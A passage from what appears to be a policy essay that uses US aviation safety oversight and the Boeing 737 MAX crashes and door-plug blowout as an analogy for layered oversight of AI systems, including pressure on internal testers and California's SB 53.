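Commercial aviation has combined these layers for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. Airlines must train their pilots and maintain their planes. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but can't write rules or impose fines. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA.

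This arrangement has a very good record. No US passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the American system also approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft, flown by foreign airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Software called MCAS could push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed.

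The safeguards provided by Boeing's engineers, the FAA and the pilots all depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct the software's errors, even though the pilots had never heard of the software. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying, although its own analysis suggested there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a repair. The developer of a hiring tool makes a similar assumption if it accepts a high error rate because it expects recruiters to catch the mistakes.

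In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the employees who did internal checks for the FAA reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and by penalising managers who interfere with their work. Employees who test AI models for their own company may face the same pressure, but SB 53 protects them only after they report a problem.

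The reforms did not prevent another failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon, though nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so neither its own inspectors nor the FAA had anything to check. The FAA then barred Boeing from increasing production of the plane until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. It could do this because a new airliner can't enter service without the FAA's certificate.
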